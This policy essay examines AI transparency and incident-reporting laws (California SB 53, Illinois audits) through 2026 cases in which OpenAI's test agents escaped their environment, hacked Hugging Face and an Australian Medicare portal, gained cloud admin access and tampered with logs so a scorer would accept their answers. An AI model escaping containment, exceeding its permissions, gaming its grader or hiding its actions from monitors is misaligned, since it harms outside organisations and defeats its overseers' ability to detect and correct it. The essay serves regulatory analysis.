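Suppose Company A promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability, and Company B promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" for such models. Both then release a model that scores 60 without adding any protection. Company A has broken the law, but Company B can say it considered safeguards and decided against them. A lawyer who saw this would advise Company A to make its framework more like Company B's.

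Supporters can reply that publication at least lets people see when a framework is vague. Large customers, insurers and journalists can compare it with a rival's, and legislators can learn which promises companies refuse to make. This should have some effect on companies that sell to banks and hospitals, but it will have much less on a developer whose customers mainly want the most capable model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against writing a specific threshold, such as a hacking score of 50, into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring every company to choose a measurable threshold of its own.

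Even a precise promise is hard to enforce if outsiders can't see whether the company kept it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned an ability that OpenAI measured indirectly and in private. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. Some redactions are necessary, since a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be dangerous. But redactions leave the public relying on the company's summary of its own results. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without stronger outside verification, the state risks enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

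Regulators should be able to see more information, but they also need people who can interpret it and companies that cooperate. Singer and colleagues, who support the law, say that California will have to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. In its lawsuit, the state also claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Despite its subpoena powers, the state was still arguing months later about what it could see.

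More funding may help with the shortage of experts. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, so the budget won't depend entirely on the legislature. But the state will hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies, which can usually pay them far more.

The fines are also small compared with what a company might gain from a violation. If delaying a model by a month would cost a developer $30 million in sales (an invented figure), the developer would lose far less by releasing it in breach of its framework, even if a $1 million fine were certain. Compliance must therefore depend mostly on companies fearing embarrassment, on the attorney general counting many violations, or on managers wanting to obey the law anyway.

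### Third-party audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law.

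Auditors will have much better access than the Midas Project had. They can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Their report must describe any material deviation from the law, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. It must also assess whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

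An audit like this could have settled much of the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's experts had judged the model's autonomy before the release, and whether internal documents had always treated the extra safeguards as conditional. But a yearly audit might have come too late to matter, because OpenAI replaced the model twice within seven months, with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

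The audit also can't fix a weak framework. The auditor assesses whether the company complied with the law, and the law lets the company write its own promises, so Company B in the earlier example could receive a clean audit.

It is also hard to keep the auditor independent. The law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want the work again next year. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits. Having few auditors makes it harder for a state to reject a lenient one, though a respected auditor might also feel more confident refusing a client.

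The developer sends California's emergency agency and attorney general only the redacted report. It must keep the full version for as long as it offers a model and for five years afterward, so investigators could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. But they would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions hid something. Giving the attorney general the full report in confidence would be a simple improvement, since the state already accepts other confidential risk summaries.

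OpenAI has since endorsed a federal plan to require third-party safety reviews of AI companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that expects to pass these reviews has good reason to want its competitors reviewed too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House bill that would combine outside audits with transparency and incident reporting. None of the eleven bills had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

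### Binding standards

Audits work best when the auditor has a standard to apply, and the EU has gone furthest toward setting one. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks, whatever they promise in their frameworks. The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, so companies still have considerable freedom in how they comply. But EU regulators can object that a safeguard is inadequate, while under SB 53 California mainly has to show that a company broke its own commitments.

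*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress weakened the draft but still overrode the state laws, developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

The main objection to binding standards is the evidence dilemma. A government that fixed a safety threshold in 2024 might have chosen a test that models could soon pass without being safe. It might also have overlooked risks that arise while a company is still testing a model. Regulators could reduce this problem by updating technical standards every few months instead of putting them in a statute, but they would need enough staff.

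An agency with the power to block models would still need disclosure, because it can't decide whether to block a model without knowing what the developer's tests found, and much of that information exists only inside the company. The agency could also use the published frameworks to learn which thresholds companies already consider practical. For example, if three developers said they would delay a model that could independently attack a power grid and a fourth did not, the agency could require all four to delay such a model.

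## Incident reporting and the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

An incident report describes a serious incident that a developer's safety framework failed to prevent. Unlike an AI label, it goes to officials whose job is to read it and who can call in experts, warn other companies or pass it to an investigator. It should therefore be much less likely than a label to go unnoticed or misunderstood.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the first serious test of California's reporting duty for frontier developers, which had been in force for six months. California officials say that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

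### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had missed signs of trouble for weeks. The table combines Hugging Face's account with dates from OpenAI's later technical report, as described in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

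| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide the test can continue |
| July 8–13 | The main attack on Hugging Face, which peaks from July 11 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
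| July 19 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that they were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The July 19 alert supports this, but it came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The danger had not passed by then. According to Axios, agents found a flaw on July 19 and then gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

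### Whether California's law applied

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the four-category definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois share.

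| Category | Did the intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without authorization, causing death or injury | No. There were no reports of stolen weights or injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No. It was an autonomous cyberattack, but the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
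| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

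Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain. Writing for the legal think tank LawAI shortly after the intrusion, they agree that the first three categories don't apply and examine each part of the fourth. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was arguably not designed to elicit this behavior, because its purpose was to measure hacking ability in a closed environment. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial harm, which Arnold and Llerena consider far short of the mass casualties or damage the law is meant to address.

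The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates its scope by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Evidence that the agents hid their actions arrived on August 26, sixteen days after Snow spoke. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to analyze the incident, found that agents had made a large effort to tamper with logs of their own actions. The main purpose was to get the software that scored the test to accept their answers as legitimately earned. OpenAI could still argue that the agents deceived a scoring program rather than the company. But the case for the fourth category is stronger than it was in July, though no court has ruled on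 it.

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the definition is circular. Determining whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows increased risk, often requires the information that a report is supposed to provide. When a case is unclear, the developer also makes the first judgment, much as New York employers decide whether their hiring software needs an audit. The result is similar to null compliance, because if the emergency office receives no reports, the public can't tell whether there were no incidents, companies missed them, or companies decided the law didn't apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

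Even a compulsory report might have revealed little. The state's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI voluntarily published a 37-page technical report, but left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. That prompt could help outsiders judge how strongly the test had pushed the agents to cheat.

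### What followed

OpenAI's announcement had effects that a confidential report might not have had. Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Meta also disclosed an incident.

California's attorney general opened the investigation that led to the November lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

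On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for AI companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents, The Next Web reported. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 with compulsory monitoring of models in training or evaluation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom a year earlier about the burden of regulation on small companies.

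In early September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws urged the leading developers to negotiate a safety pact on the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They presented it as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

No amendment to SB 53's reporting rules appears to have passed. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed, among other things, to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

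### Evidence from data breaches and aviation

AI incident reporting is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The closest legal precedent with good data is breach notification, which requires a company to tell people when it has lost their personal information. US states adopted these laws at different times, starting with California in 2003, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

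Breach notification probably helps a little. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit, and companies may spend more on security to avoid having to send one. SB 53 doesn't give victims a similar chance to protect themselves, because it doesn't require a developer to tell them. Breach laws don't fill this gap, because they put the duty to notify on the company that lost the data, which in July was Hugging Face, rather than on the developer whose agents broke in.

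Aviation offers a more ambitious model. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of hazards and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details, warns the industry about urgent problems and publishes many of the reports in a database. NASA can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must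 report accidents separately.

A rule like SB 53's would have covered the TWA crash but not the United near miss. OpenAI's warnings in May and June resemble the near miss because they revealed the problem before agents broke into Hugging Face.

It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety record is due to these reports, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Aviation also has far more people who might report, and they report their own mistakes rather than their employer's. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report would rarely hide its identity. An AI version could still copy the limited protection from penalties, which would give developers and their staff a reason to report early.

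### Harm or near misses

The strongest argument for requiring reports of near misses is that governments usually learn of mass-casualty events without a special law. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything likely to change how the government or the public understands the risk, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or a failed safeguard. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

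The drawback is the volume of reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and OpenAI has had billions of test and training runs to review. If only one run in a million produced something reportable (an invented rate), a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. A small state office could easily overlook the important ones, and officials might become fatigued, as people do when they see too many security warnings.

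A narrower trigger would keep the number of reports down. OpenAI's proposal to California defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It might not cover the June 27 alert, when staff knew that agents were moving through OpenAI's own network but not that they would attack anyone else. Adding any unauthorized escape from a test environment to the definition would remove the doubt. This criterion would also be easier to apply than SB 53's fourth category, because engineers can establish that an agent reached the internet without deciding whether it meant to deceive them.

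Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies file a brief notice first, then a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident or when officials request it. A brief notice on June 27 might have led someone more senior to reconsider the decision to continue the test. This is speculation, but drinking-water reports seem to have had a similar effect on utilities.

### Public or confidential reports

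SB 53 reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, but the emergency office and the attorney general can share them with the governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and a company that expects bad headlines may tell the government as little as it can. But Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, skeptics and employees of rival companies helped analyze the Hugging Face breach because they could discuss it openly. A sensible compromise would be a confidential report at first and a public version once a fix is available.

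Voluntary publication is a poor substitute for mandated disclosure because the company chooses what to publish. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

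OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, with reports on six cases from the previous six months. By October 16 it had published 19 reports, most of them on cases from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These disclosures go beyond what any law required, and they give researchers evidence they would otherwise lack. They may also make OpenAI look worse than competitors that have published nothing, whether or not those competitors' agents behave better. A legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage by applying to all of these companies.

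OpenAI also set limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but the period they examined ended on July 13, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded. In their report, they could therefore describe the agents' actions in much more detail than the reasons OpenAI took a week to notice the attack. A regulator with investigative powers wouldn't have to accept these limits.

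### Deadlines and detection

Reporting deadlines vary widely. California allows 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's law will allow 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki episode doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories, according to the same article.

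None of these deadlines would have affected the Hugging Face announcement, because OpenAI made it a day after finding the evidence. A breach in Australia is a better test of them. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It retrieved some non-public data but, according to the government, no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

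| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has no record of the breach | June 19 to August 12, at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI has a record but has not told Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| The responsible agency has an email, but the prime minister's office doesn't know | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

If the reporting period had started on August 12, a 15-day deadline would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before August 12. SB 53 almost certainly didn't cover the breach, and a report under it would have gone to California rather than Australia.

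The last nine days show that where a notice goes also matters. OpenAI emailed an address that the agency Services Australia uses for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable and said it had taken "way too long." Governments could avoid some of this delay by giving developers a contact point that is staffed at all hours.

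Late detection is harder to fix. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old records, and Anthropic found its three incidents the same way. Because SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents badly may never have to report anything. A short deadline could also discourage companies from looking closely. Requiring monitoring, as OpenAI proposes, therefore matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days, though it would regulate what companies do as well as what they disclose.

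Reports from victims can sometimes make up for a developer's poor monitoring. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites members of the public to report critical safety incidents too. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. An agency that received this information could have asked every frontier developer to check its records for the previous week. This might have led OpenAI to its own agents before July 19, when they broke into its cloud infrastructure. Victim reports would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because the Australian authorities had not noticed the breach either.
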